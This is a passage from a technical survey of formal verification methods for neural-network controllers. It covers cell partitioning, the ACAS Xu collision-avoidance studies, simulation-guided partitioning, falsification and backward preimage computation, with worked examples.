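The cells without a flag link only to one another. A trajectory that starts in one of them can never leave them, so they form an invariant set that contains no unsafe state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, write the flagging rule as a recursion in which F(c) is 1 for an unsafe cell and, for any other cell, the maximum of F(c′) over all cells c′ that c links to.

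In the clipped-controller example, the interval from 0 to 3 is divided into 32 equal cells. The first pass flags the four cells above 2.625, from which the state can exceed 3 in one step. The next four passes flag three, two, one and one more, and the sixth changes nothing. The remaining cells cover [0, 1.96875], and the system stays safe forever from any start in that region. The true limit is 2. The region is smaller than the five-step region because it excludes starts that become unsafe after more than five steps. For example, a start at 2.05 is inside the five-step region, but its trajectory passes 3 at step 8.

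This method divides the space into safe and unknown cells only, because a flag does not prove that a cell is unsafe. The last cell flagged in the example runs from 1.96875 to 2.0625 and includes safe starts up to 2. Rounding each step outward to whole cells also creates links that no trajectory follows.

Katz and colleagues used the graph on a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, steered by a network that sees only camera images. Gridding the images directly is infeasible, because even two divisions for each of the 128 pixels would make 2¹²⁸ cells. They therefore trained a second network to generate the image for a given position and heading, with two extra inputs for variations such as how much of the centreline is visible. With this network joined to the controller, they only had to grid the two state variables, which took 128 × 128, or 16,384, cells. They used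 the graph to certify that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The unresolved starts on the runway are near an edge, with the aircraft pointing outward. Following the links forward also showed that, from anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. Both results hold for images that the generator can produce, and a real camera image may lie outside that set.

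A cell that links to itself is harmless in the proof that the state stays below 3, but it blocks a proof that the system reaches a goal, because the analysis can't rule out that the system stays in the cell forever. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, ran into this problem with the mountain car, a car that must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. They kept splitting cells until none linked to itself, which took 341,523 cells for just two state variables. Many of these are at low speeds, where the position hardly changes in one step. The resulting graph proved that the car reaches the goal from every position and velocity in the model, even with a limited disturbance on its motor. They also tried replacing the network verifier with 100 random samples per cell. Sampling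 found every possible action in all cells but one, but a single missing link is enough to invalidate the proof.

Cells can also have shapes other than boxes. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of finitely many regions, and *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) divides the space along the borders of those regions. If the plant is also linear, a set is invariant exactly when the motion does not point outward at the corners of these pieces that lie on the set's boundary. Checking these corners therefore shows whether the system stays in the set for all time, without relying on loose bounds for any cell. However, the method requires a linear plant, and it tests a proposed set instead of mapping which starting states are safe.

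### Aircraft collision avoidance

Checks on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks usually concern a single output. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) asked instead whether the aircraft avoid each other. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already verified two simplified systems with cell-to-cell reachability, but Clavière and colleagues object that this work checked only separate instants. At a closing speed of 1,300 feet per second, an intruder can cross a collision circle 1,000 feet wide between two checks one second apart. Their own reachable tubes also cover all the time between checks.

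In the model used by Clavière and colleagues, the aircraft detects an intruder 8,000 feet away. A network picks one of five turn rates once per second, and coming within 500 feet of the intruder counts as a collision. The two aircraft fly at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, and the intruder keeps a straight course, so the starting states differ only in where on the detection circle the intruder appears and which way it is heading. Clavière and colleagues divided the circle into 629 arcs and the headings into 316 intervals, which gives 198,764 cells. They had to divide the circle because a single box around it would also contain its centre, where the aircraft would already have collided. When the proof failed for a cell, they split it into eight smaller cells, repeating the process up to a maximum of two splits.

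After about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, the method had proved 90.3% of the starting set safe until the intruder leaves range, within a 20-second limit. The share was about 75% for intruders approaching from the left or right and between 85% and 100% for those from other directions. Approaches from the left or right also took around 50 times as long to check.

Clavière and colleagues' method proves no cell unsafe, so the remaining 9.7% may be dangerous or merely hard to analyse. The evidence that side approaches are the most dangerous is therefore weaker than they suggest. Wherever a box of states allows several turn rates, the number of boxes to follow can grow fivefold every second. To prevent this, the method merges boxes until at most five remain, which loosens the tube most where the network's choice is least certain. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype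 is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) later worked backward from collisions and found real ones, so some of the undecided cells plausibly contain collisions too.

Fixing the two speeds also narrows the result considerably. Dividing each speed into 32 intervals would multiply the number of cells by 1,024, and at the same time per cell, the computation would take more than 33 years instead of 12 days. The cells are independent, so more processors would shorten this in proportion.

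### How many undecided cells are due to loose bounds

König and colleagues directly measured what Clavière and colleagues had to leave open, using decision-tree controllers that divide the state space along the axes and apply one action in each part. In the mountain-car problem, the car starts at rest within an interval of positions and has to reach the goal within 200 steps. For each of six controllers, they divided this interval into 1,024 cells, tried to verify every cell and then simulated 1,024 runs from each one.

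Of the 6,144 cells, 2,737 had no proof. In 2,698 of these (98.6%), the controller missed the goal in at least one simulated run, so no verifier could have certified the whole cell. Loose bounds can therefore explain at most 39 of the missing proofs, and at most 18 among any one controller's 1,024 cells. Some starting states in the 2,698 cells may still be safe, and dividing those cells more finely might allow the safe parts to be certified.

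Retraining helps more than further splitting when the controller itself is at fault. The VESPA method starts half of the new training runs in the cells that fail. With the original controllers, a finer division into 16,384 cells gave proofs for 55.7% of the cells on average. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for the whole interval, compared with 46 of 60 when retraining did not use the failing cells.

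For cart-pole, König and colleagues began with one box in four dimensions and noted the step at which the verifier first reported a violation. They then cut the part of the box responsible into 16 pieces. In 16 of 21 cases, all 16 pieces passed that step, so the reported violation had been due at least partly to loose bounds. The median error in a single step was at most 0.02% of the width of the set. The error grows because a set that extends slightly too far can overlap the next part of the tree, where a different action applies, and the verifier then has to follow a second set that may not correspond to any real trajectory.

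## Using simulation and counterexamples to decide where to verify

A partition algorithm that takes cells in a fixed order wastes many verifier calls on mixed and loose cells that it cannot settle yet. Simulation can predict many of these failed calls with little computation, because it follows one starting state at a time, whereas each verifier call computes a tube for a whole cell. In a cart-pole experiment by Geng and colleagues, 1,000 simulations took about 1.5 seconds, and 13,718 verifier calls used almost all the rest of an 800-second budget. One call therefore took about as long as 40 simulations.

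A simulated run that violates the property proves that its starting state is unsafe in the model, but no number of safe runs proves a whole cell safe. Manganaris and colleagues point out that falsification and verification differ logically by a single negation. In practice, a search for a counterexample can skip most of the set and stop at the first failure, but a proof of safety has to cover every point.

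The algorithm should therefore use simulation to choose where to run the verifier, and only the verifier should label cells. If simulations suggest that a cell is safe when it contains an unsafe start, the verifier's tube for that cell reaches the unsafe states, and the cell stays unknown. If they suggest that a cell is mixed when all of it is safe, the algorithm cuts it needlessly and calls the verifier several times when one call would have been enough. Both mistakes waste time and may leave a smaller certified region when time runs out, but every cell in that region still has its own proof.

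### Refining the cells that stick out

The first methods of this kind aimed to bound a network's outputs tightly, not to map safe starting states. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) first simulates the network on sampled inputs and draws the smallest box around the outputs. The final estimate must contain this box, so an input cell whose computed outputs lie inside it cannot enlarge the estimate, and the algorithm stops dividing that cell. It bisects the other cells until they reach a minimum width. The method was tested on a small network that predicts the position of the end of a robot arm from its two joint angles. Using 1,000 simulations, it needed 397 cells and 0.14 seconds, while a uniform grid needed 16,384 cells and 4.4 seconds to get the same output range.

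Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, changed the order in which cells are cut. Their greedy rule always cuts the cell whose computed outputs extend furthest beyond the simulated ones, because that cell keeps the estimate from shrinking. On a small random network, the rule came within 2% of the true output area in two seconds, and its error was at least 79% lower than the older order's with the same bounds. The greedy order is not always better. On another network, with a limit of 100 bound computations, its error was larger than the older order's when the estimate was a box (0.053 against 0.012) but smaller when the estimate was a convex hull (0.067 against 0.109). The choice of bounds mattered far more than the order. With interval bounds, the greedy rule's error for the box was 3.44.

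*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) applies the greedy rule to closed loops. Its method simulates the system from sampled initial states, records the extremes at each time step, and refines the initial cell whose reachable tube extends furthest beyond those extremes.

All these rules tighten a single reachable set, but certifying a region requires different priorities. Refining a tube gains nothing if it extends far beyond the simulated states on the side away from the unsafe states. When a tube extends only slightly too far but reaches the unsafe states, one more cut may be enough to certify its cell.

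### Predicting the safety margin

Geng and colleagues state the goal directly. Given a starting set S₀ and a time budget B, they look for a division of S₀ into cells that solves

maximize the total volume of the cells proved safe or proved unsafe

subject to total computing time ≤ B

The time includes running simulations and fitting any model to them, so a guidance rule has to save more verifier time than it uses. Proofs of safety and proofs of violation count equally toward the certified share, so a high share means that little is unknown, but the safe part may still be small.

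Each of their controllers reads a 96 × 96 pixel greyscale camera image and outputs an action. As in the runway study by Katz and colleagues, a second network, the camera model, generates the images, and the proofs hold only for those images. Every verifier call passes a cell through the camera model, the controller and the equations of motion 20 times in a row.

The method first simulates 1,000 runs from random starts and records the safety margin ρ of each. It then fits a Gaussian process to these margins. This statistical model estimates the margin at starts that were not simulated, giving a predicted margin μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for any start s. The predicted border between safe and unsafe starts is where μ(s) = 0. The model stays fixed from then on, and the method uses it to decide which cells to verify first, which to cut without verifying, and how to cut cells that seem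 to contain both safe and unsafe starts.

Cells wait in order of the volume that the method expects to certify:

p(X) = |X| · q(X)

q(X) = min{ m(X)/W, 1 }

Here |X| is the volume of cell X, m(X) is the smallest value of |μ| in the cell, and W is the width of the margin bounds that the verifier computed for the larger cell that X came from. The ratio compares the predicted distance from the border with the looseness of the bounds. If every margin in the cell is at least W, bounds of width W cannot reach zero, and the verifier will succeed. Suppose W is 0.10. A cell that fills 1/16 of the starting set, with a smallest predicted margin of 0.02, has q = 0.2 and p = 0.0125. A cell a quarter of that size, with a smallest margin of 0.15, has q = 1 and p = 0.0156, so the verifier checks it first.

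Where |μ| ≤ σ, the model's prediction is too uncertain to determine the sign of the margin, and the method cuts the cell without calling the verifier. It treats an unknown cell as mixed if μ changes sign inside it, and cuts that cell along the dimension in which μ varies most, to separate the safe and unsafe parts as quickly as possible. If a cell treated as mixed is already at the minimum width, the method marks it unknown without calling the verifier.

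This last shortcut can permanently reduce coverage. On the mountain-car task, every variant that used the Gaussian process left 1.01% of the starting set unknown, compared with 0.94% for the two variants that used the same bounds without it. This is probably because the model wrongly classified a few of the smallest cells as mixed, so the verifier never checked them.

### Which bounding tool to call

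Verification requires bounds on the camera model and controller together, and Geng and colleagues compared four ways to compute them. CROWN runs a separate backward pass for every neuron, which is slow when one layer produces thousands of pixels. A version of linear relaxation from the auto_LiRPA library avoids this by combining forward and backward passes. The other two methods are interval bounds and StarV, which uses approximate star sets. The table gives averages over ten boxes of starting states, each verified in a single call without splitting.

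| Bounding tool | Cart-pole: width of margin bounds | Cart-pole: time per box | Braking: width of margin bounds | Braking: time per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.695 | 0.07 s | 1.960 | 0.13 s |
| Forward and backward linear relaxation | 0.013 | 0.8 s | 0.624 | 1.9 s |
| CROWN | 0.010 | 53 s | 0.231 | 98 s |
| StarV | 0.010 | 894 s | 0.205 | 149 s |

Geng and colleagues chose the combined linear relaxation. Interval bounds are too loose for any amount of splitting within the budget to compensate. On cart-pole, 132,689 calls with interval bounds certified nothing. CROWN's bounds are hardly tighter than the combined relaxation's on cart-pole. On the braking task they are less than half as wide, but CROWN could process only about eight boxes in 800 seconds, one after another. It might therefore be worth using CROWN only for cells on which the combined relaxation has failed,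 though Geng and colleagues did not test this.

In a tutorial, Everett reports a similar trade-off for a much simpler system, an object whose acceleration the controller sets directly. A slow, tighter method applied to the whole starting set took 43 seconds. A fast linear-programming method applied to 16 pieces of the set took 0.26 seconds and had a sixth of the error. Using the slow method on all 16 pieces cut the error to about a third of the fast method's, but took 11 minutes.

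Geng and colleagues also measured where the looseness comes from. For each box, they compared the widths of three tubes. The first encloses 4,096 simulated runs and stands in for the true tube. The second uses the exact range of actions, estimated on a dense grid, so only the equations of motion add error. The third is the tube that the verifier computes. The share of the excess width that comes from the networks is then

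η = (W_verifier − W_motion) / (W_verifier − W_true)

For example, if the three widths were 1, 1.5 and 3, η would be 1.5/2, or 75%. The measured averages for the four tasks ranged from 67% to 78%. Geng and colleagues attribute this share to the vision part of the loop, but it covers both the camera model and the controller, and the experiment does not separate them. The share grew with the size of the box, from 36–62% for boxes 1% as wide as the starting set in each varied dimension to 83–96% for boxes 10% as wide. So in large cells, a cut helps most if it narrows the range of images and actions.

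A cut can only do that if the images depend on the state alone. Some earlier camera models have extra random inputs to make the pictures more varied, and the verifier has to allow for the whole range of these inputs in every cell, however small. When Geng and colleagues put such a generator in the cart-pole loop, even the smallest boxes had wide tubes, and the margin bounds were 0.963 wide on average, compared with 0.014 for their own model without random inputs.

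### Cutting loose cells by their effect on the actions

The predicted margin is no help in cutting a loose cell. It estimates how safe a start is, but not how much error the verifier adds. Geng and colleagues therefore use a second rule for unknown cells that do not look mixed. For each dimension d, they imagine cutting the cell X in half along d, simulate one run from the centre of each half, and add up the differences between the controller's actions:

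S_d(X) = Σ ‖u_t⁽¹⁾ − u_t⁽²⁾‖₁, summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

Here u_t⁽¹⁾ and u_t⁽²⁾ are the actions at step t in the two runs, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. This is called the action-divergence score. The method cuts along the dimension with the highest score, because a large difference suggests that the cut will remove much of the range of actions.

A toy example shows why the sum runs over the whole horizon. A trolley rolls at constant velocity v, so its position x grows by v at every step. The controller reads only the position and outputs u = −x. We ignore the action's effect on the motion to keep the arithmetic simple. The cell covers x and v each from 0 to 0.4, and the horizon is four steps.

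- Cutting along x gives runs that start at x = 0.1 and x = 0.3 with the same velocity. Their actions differ by 0.2 at every step, and the score is 0.8.
- Cutting along v gives runs that start at the same place with velocities 0.1 and 0.3. Their actions differ by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the score is 1.2.

The rule splits the velocity range, although velocity has no effect on the first action. A rule based on only one step would give velocity a score of zero and split the position range instead.

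### Results on four tasks

Geng and colleagues tested their method against six alternatives. In the cart-pole task, the starting set covers ranges of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright for 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. In the braking task, a car approaches a stationary one from 6 to 8 metres away at 6 to 6.4 metres per second, and must stop within 3.5 metres of it without hitting it. The starting set for this task has four dimensions: distance, speed, braking strength and a base deceleration, the last two of which represent brake wear and road friction. The pendulum task has two dimensions. The table shows the share of the starting set still unknown after 800 seconds, or after 400 for the pendulum.

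| Order of cells | Dimension that the method cuts | Cart-pole | Braking | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | all | 27.46% | 87.21% | 22.68% |
| Predicted margin | all | 21.88% | 80.55% | 20.44% |
| Predicted margin | widest | 17.94% | 76.39% | 12.64% |
| Predicted margin | the one in which the predicted margin varies most | 63.36% | 60.96% | 4.29% |
| Predicted margin | the one with the largest immediate effect on the action | 86.11% | 83.25% | 7.85% |
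| Furthest beyond the simulated runs | widest | 33.29% | 96.28% | 37.37% |
| Predicted margin | by action divergence if loose, by predicted margin if mixed | 8.18% | 55.55% | 4.31% |

On cart-pole, the full method reduced the unknown share to 8.18%. Geng and colleagues compare this with the 21.88% in the table's second row, but the table also shows how much each step contributed. Ordering and skipping cells by predicted margin lowered the share from 27.46% to 21.88%. Cutting one dimension at a time, which produces 2 new cells instead of 16, lowered it to 17.94%, even without a careful choice of dimension. Choosing the dimension by its effect on the actions lowered it to 8.18%, about half of the total improvement. The full method was also the only one to certify 90% of the cart-pole set within the budget, after 556 seconds, even though it spent 70 seconds on simulation.

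Two of the rival rules did much worse on cart-pole than cutting every dimension. One, which applies the rule for mixed cells to all cells, left 63.36% unknown. The cart's velocity hardly affects whether the pole stays up for 0.4 seconds, so the predicted margin is nearly constant along that dimension. The rule therefore made only 6% of its cuts along velocity, compared with 34% for the full method. But velocity changes where the cart appears in later images, which changes the actions and widens the tube.

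The other rule comes from ReluVal, a verifier for networks in isolation, and left 86.11% unknown. It multiplies the cell's width in each dimension by the slope of the current action with respect to that dimension. A single image does not show velocity, so the slope with respect to velocity is zero and the rule never cut the cart's velocity. As in the trolley example, velocity's effect appears only at later steps. On the pendulum, where the starting set has no counterpart to the cart's velocity, both rules did far better than cutting every dimension, and the first rule matched the full method.

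The greedy rule for reachable sets left 33.29% of cart-pole and 96.28% of the braking task unknown, both worse than taking the largest cells first without any simulation. It prioritizes cells from the loosest tubes, which are often the least likely to yield a proof. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the rule was built for another purpose and does not specify which dimension to cut, so Geng and colleagues had to add that part.

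The braking result is the best of the seven but still poor. About 80% of 50,176 sampled starts satisfied the property, so a shortage of safe starts does not explain the result. The method settled only 44.45% of the starting set, counting proofs of both safety and violation, which leaves at least 35% of the set safe but unproved. The car can fail by braking too little or too much, so the safe region has two borders, and the bounds for this task are loose. The full method made 53% of its cuts along the braking strength and the base deceleration, neither of which appears in any image. With four dimensions to cut, it ran out of time long before the cells were small enough.

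### What a failed search shows

Simulations can also be used to look for failures directly. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, describe the most common approach as minimizing the safety margin. The search simulates from one starting state, measures the margin, and uses the results so far to pick the next start, until the margin falls below zero. One popular version, Bayesian optimization, often fits a Gaussian process to the margins, as Geng and colleagues do. Elimelech and colleagues warn that people often choose such models' assumptions about the margin's smoothness for convenience, and that performance can drop sharply when a property combines several requirements. In a search for failures, a poor model may steer every simulation away from the region where failures occur, so the user sees only safe runs. In Geng and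 colleagues' method, the same poor model reduces coverage, but the verifier still checks every cell before it counts as safe.

A counterexample proves a failure only in the system that produced it. When experiments on the real system are expensive, the search for counterexamples can run on a learned substitute. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, replay every counterexample from the substitute on the system under test. If the system does not fail, they add the new run to the training data, improve the substitute and search again.

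A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose the margin of a start x between 0 and 1 is 1 − 0.5x, except in a strip 0.0001 wide around x = 0.3, where it drops to −0.1. The probability that a thousand random starts all miss the strip is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A gradient search, which follows the slope of the margin downhill in small steps, does no better. From almost any start, it ends at x = 1, where the margin is 0.5, unless one of its steps lands in the strip. Repeating the search from other starts almost always gives the same result, which can look like strong evidence of safety.

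Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, showed that real networks can hide failures in this way. They trained image-style classifiers to give a wrong answer at one chosen point near an input and to resist gradient attacks everywhere else around it. They kept the margin of the wrong answer small because a clear error made the point easier for attacks to find. They then discarded every planted failure that a stronger attack could still find, which left 206 in 26 networks. Because these failures were planted, they do not show how often ordinary training produces hidden ones. The cart-pole controller in the previous section, which failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, shows that failures that sampling rarely finds can also arise without being planted.

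Zhou and colleagues built the collection to test verifiers. Developers usually check a proof of safety by looking for a counterexample, but failing to find one does not show that the proof is correct. At the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every case in one set of problems, and no other entrant could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Using the networks with planted failures, Zhou and colleagues found bugs in Marabou, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of the test in which every case has a counterexample, so any claimed proof indicates a bug.

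Unlike a search, a sound verifier cannot miss the strip. The true margin in the strip is −0.1, so any cell that contains it has a lower bound of at most −0.1 and is never certified as safe. If the algorithm keeps halving the range from 0 to 1 down to a width of 1/256, the minimum that Geng and colleagues use in two dimensions, and the bounds are tight, it certifies every cell except the one around 0.3. A Gaussian process fitted to 1,000 random runs would probably predict that this cell is safe too. When a small cell stays unknown despite such a prediction, either its bound is loose or it contains a failure, and simulation can now help to find out which. The strip fills only 0.01% of the original range but 2.6% of the remaining cell, so 200 random runs inside that cell would have a more than 99% chance of hitting it.

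## Computing the region backward from the outcome

A simulated run shows the outcome for only one starting state. In some systems, an algorithm can expand that run into a region of starting states with the same outcome, without a separate call to a verifier. This is one way to compute a certified region backward. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes forward analysis, which bounds the outputs for a given set of inputs, from backward analysis, which looks for the inputs that meet a condition on the outputs. Backward analysis does not require guessing how to divide up the starting states, but inverting a network is harder than running it because very different inputs can produce the same output.

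### Growing polytopes around simulated runs

Sadraddini and colleagues assume that the plant and the controller are both piecewise affine. Each consists of finitely many pieces, and on each piece the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. ReLU networks have this form, and so do decision trees with a fixed action at each leaf. The algorithm collects polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides, in a safe list and an unsafe list. The safe list starts with the goal region. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

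1. Sample a state x₀ that no polytope covers yet.
2. Simulate from x₀ until the run enters a listed polytope, reaches the goal or leaves the permitted states. Discard the run if it reaches a time limit first.
3. At each step t, record which ReLUs are active. With these fixed, the next state is Aₜx + bₜ for every state x in a surrounding piece Cₜ.
4. Look for a large polytope around x₀ that stays inside Cₜ at every step and ends inside the region where the run stopped.
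5. Add this polytope and its later images to the safe or the unsafe list.

The polytope at step t is Pₜ = x̄ₜ + GₜP_b, where P_b is a fixed shape such as a cube, x̄ₜ is the centre, and the matrix Gₜ stretches and tilts the shape. Because the closed loop is affine on each piece, the next polytope follows exactly:

x̄ₜ₊₁ = Aₜx̄ₜ + bₜ

Gₜ₊₁ = AₜGₜ

The requirements in step 4 are linear in the unknown matrix entries, so a linear program can find the polytope quickly. The polytope's volume is not linear in those entries, so Sadraddini and colleagues maximize the sum of the diagonal entries of G₀ instead. Each polytope maps into the next one along its run, and the last maps into one already listed, so each list grows as a tree.

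The one-variable system with the clipped controller illustrates one round. Its closed loop is x′ = 0.5x up to x = 1 and x′ = 1.5x − 1 above that. Let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.5 and the permitted states |x| ≤ 3. A run from 1.6 passes through 1.4, 1.1 and 0.65 and reaches the goal at 0.325. An interval of half-width g around 1.6 grows to half-width 1.5g around 1.4 and 2.25g around 1.1. The interval around 1.1 must not extend below 1, where the slope changes, so g can be at most 0.1/2.25, or about 0.044. This run certifies the starts from about 1.56 to 1.64 and the corresponding intervals around 1.4, 1.1 and 0.65. A later run from 1.73 can stop after one step because it lands at 1.595, inside a certified interval.

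Every start from 0 up to just below 2 reaches the goal, so the first interval is much smaller than it could be. The change of slope at 1 limits the interval, although nothing dangerous happens there. Sadraddini and colleagues consider this a major drawback of their method. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ pieces, and smaller pieces require more polytopes to fill the same region.

The method comes with a proof that it is probabilistically complete, meaning that if it runs forever, it covers the whole interior of the true safe and unsafe sets with probability 1. The proof assumes that the sampler can hit every region of nonzero volume, and that the linear program has a nonzero chance of returning a polytope of at least some minimum volume, which is the same for all samples. The second assumption fails near a border. A start at 2 never reaches the goal, and the program centres the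 polytope on the sample, so the half-width around a start at 1.99 cannot exceed 0.01. A minimum that shrinks towards the border would be more realistic. The theorem also gives no rate, so a user cannot predict from it how much of the space a thousand samples will cover.

In the experiment with a pendulum beside a wall, the angle must stay within 0.12 of upright, and the wall is at 0.1. The goal is a small box around the upright position, from which a classical linear controller can take over. For the largest neural controller, each linear program took less than 0.1 seconds on average. But all the verified networks were tiny, and one had four layers of two ReLUs. Sadraddini and colleagues had trained a network by reinforcement learning, but it was too large for the method, and they could not train a small one that way. So they trained small networks to imitate a conventional controller, and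 these performed poorly. Decision trees copied from the large network handled the wall well but failed at negative angles and low speeds, where their few constant actions are too coarse.

The starts from which the pendulum keeps bouncing against the wall belong to an invariant set outside the goal, an accidental result of training. The fixed point at x = 2 plays the same role in the one-variable system. Since the algorithm discards runs that reach the time limit, these starts look the same on the map as starts it has not sampled. Sadraddini and colleagues had to inspect the runs by hand to recognise the bouncing. As the rest of the map fills up, a growing share of the samples lands among the trapped starts and is wasted.

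### Preimages from linear bounds

Linear bounds can cover many pieces of the network at once, whereas a polytopic tree has to stay within one piece at a time. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) uses linear bounds to approximate a preimage, the set of inputs that a network maps into a given set of outputs. The paper's example is a network that reads a position on a 2 × 2 grid and scores four parking lots, one in each quarter. The preimage of "lot 1" is the set of positions where y₁, the score for lot 1, is at least as high as each of the other three scores.

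For each of these conditions, a CROWN-style backward pass computes a linear lower bound on the difference between two scores. A verifier usually takes the minimum of this bound over the box and keeps only that number. The preimage method keeps the whole linear function. Wherever the lower bound is at least zero, the true difference is too, so each bound marks off a half-space of inputs that meet one condition. The intersection of the half-spaces and the box is a polytope that lies entirely inside the preimage. For the whole grid, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, an extended version of the method, give two of the three half-spaces as

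−4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 ≥ 0

0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63 ≥ 0

The position (0.5, 0.5) satisfies both inequalities. The position (0.9, 0.5) is also in lot 1, but the first expression equals −0.23 there, so the polytope excludes it. Upper bounds give an outer polytope in the same way, and the true preimage lies between the two.

Instead of choosing the slopes of the lower ReLU lines to get the best worst-case bound, Zhang and colleagues choose them to make the polytope large. They sample N points xⱼ in the box C and maximize a smooth version of the number that fall inside:

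volume ≈ (vol(C)/N) Σⱼ σ(minᵢ gᵢ(xⱼ))

Here gᵢ is the lower bound for condition i, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Every choice of slopes gives a valid polytope, so a sampling error can make the polytope smaller than necessary but cannot add a wrong input to it.

A single polytope seldom fits the preimage well, so the algorithm picks the subregion with the largest estimated gap in volume between the preimage and its polytope, and halves it along the input dimension that adds the most volume. Images have too many dimensions to split this way, so for them it splits on the sign of a neuron's input, choosing the neuron that divides the sampled points most evenly. The table compares the 2023 version with an exact method, which could not handle the two larger controllers. Coverage is the estimated share of the true preimage that the polytopes fill.

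| Network | Exact method | Approximation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, average of 4 outputs | 13 polytopes in 53 minutes | 4 polytopes in 0.7 seconds | 93.7% |
| Vertical collision avoidance, average of 9 networks | 131 polytopes in 106 minutes | 12 polytopes in 11 seconds | 91.0% |
| Cart-pole, widest input range | not possible | 32 polytopes in 27 seconds | 76.5% |
| Formation flight (Dubinsrejoin), widest input range | not possible | 1,002 polytopes in 21 minutes | 57.6% |

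When a verifier returns "false" for a whole region, these polytopes can still show where in it the property holds. On one cart-pole box, α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to report that the property did not hold. The preimage method took 3.6 seconds to return two polytopes that cover 94.9% of the inputs for which it does hold. The polytopes do not overlap, so their volumes can be added. Zhang and colleagues used this to prove that, in one collision-avoidance scenario, the network gives the correct advice on at least 90% of the input volume. They computed the volume exactly because a sampled estimate could have been too high.

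*PREMAP* improves the choice of cuts. Early polytopes are often empty, and then every cut appears to gain nothing. The new rule also measures how close the sampled points come to satisfying the bounds, and on three control tasks it halved the average time to reach the same coverage. When the new version splits on a neuron, it also uses the resulting condition to tighten the bounds throughout the network. For a classifier of handwritten digits with noise of up to 0.09 on every pixel, this raised coverage from 16.5% to 75.1% and cut the time from 507 to 366 seconds. The published tables do not show a speed-up on every task. For a medium input range in formation flight, the 2023 version needed 61 polytopes and 78 seconds for about 75% coverage, while Zhang and colleagues later reported 409 polytopes and 324 seconds, perhaps because other settings had changed.

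*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) speeds up the method again and extends it to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. It also allows some inputs to be more likely than others, as they usually are in a closed loop.

### Why one step back is not enough

The preimage of "push left" is the set of states where the cart-pole network pushes left, but it doesn't show whether the pole stays up. Finding the states from which it does requires inverting the network and the plant together, over every step up to the horizon. In the one-variable system, the next state stays at or below 3 if 1.5x − 1 ≤ 3, which means x ≤ 2.667. A start at 2.5 passes this test, but moves to 2.75 and then exceeds 3 on the following step. Using each preimage as the target for the next one accounts for these later steps. The limit then falls from 2.667 to 2.444, 2.296, 2.198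 and 2.132, and the last value is the border of the five-step safe set that the partition algorithm approached from both sides. With more steps, the limit approaches 2.

With a real network, each step back uses an approximation, and the errors accumulate as they do in a forward tube. An inner approximation of a safe set shrinks at every step. It also becomes a union of many polytopes. *PREMAP* accepts only one polyhedron as its output set, so the next step needs a separate computation for each polytope.

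*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ) of a starting state and the state it leads to at time t. Restricting x₁ to a starting set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting xₜ to a target set gives the backward one. The method applies to networks with internal memory, for which most earlier closed-loop work had proved only stability.

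### Working backward from aircraft collisions

ACAS Xu is a larger example of the difference between one step and a closed loop. A network may be proved to advise a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, but Bak and Tran point out that this does not prove that the turn is sharp enough or that the advice stays the same a second later. They therefore worked backward from collisions, defined as a separation of less than 500 feet at the same altitude, to check whether any path could lead to one from a starting separation of more than 60,760 feet. They let both aircraft's speeds vary over the full range for which the networks were trained, up to 1,200 feet per second, whereas Clavière and colleagues had fixed the speeds in their forward study.

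Instead of inverting the networks, Bak and Tran altered the system. An added layer rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before a network reads them. The networks can then receive only finitely many different inputs, and running a network once on a grid point gives its advice for every state that rounds to it. Between two decisions the advice is constant, so one second of motion is a linear map that a matrix can reverse exactly. The search works as follows:

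1. Divide all collision states into small polytopes, and combine each with every possible last advice.
2. Reverse one second of motion under that advice.
3. Run the networks on all grid points in the resulting set, and keep the parts where they give the assumed advice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing remains or a part contains a valid starting state.

If nothing remains for any polytope, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches a valid start, Bak and Tran replay the run from there on the original, unrounded system. A collision in the replay is a real counterexample. If there is no collision, they halve one of the grid spacings and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a real counterexample or a proof that the rounded system is safe.

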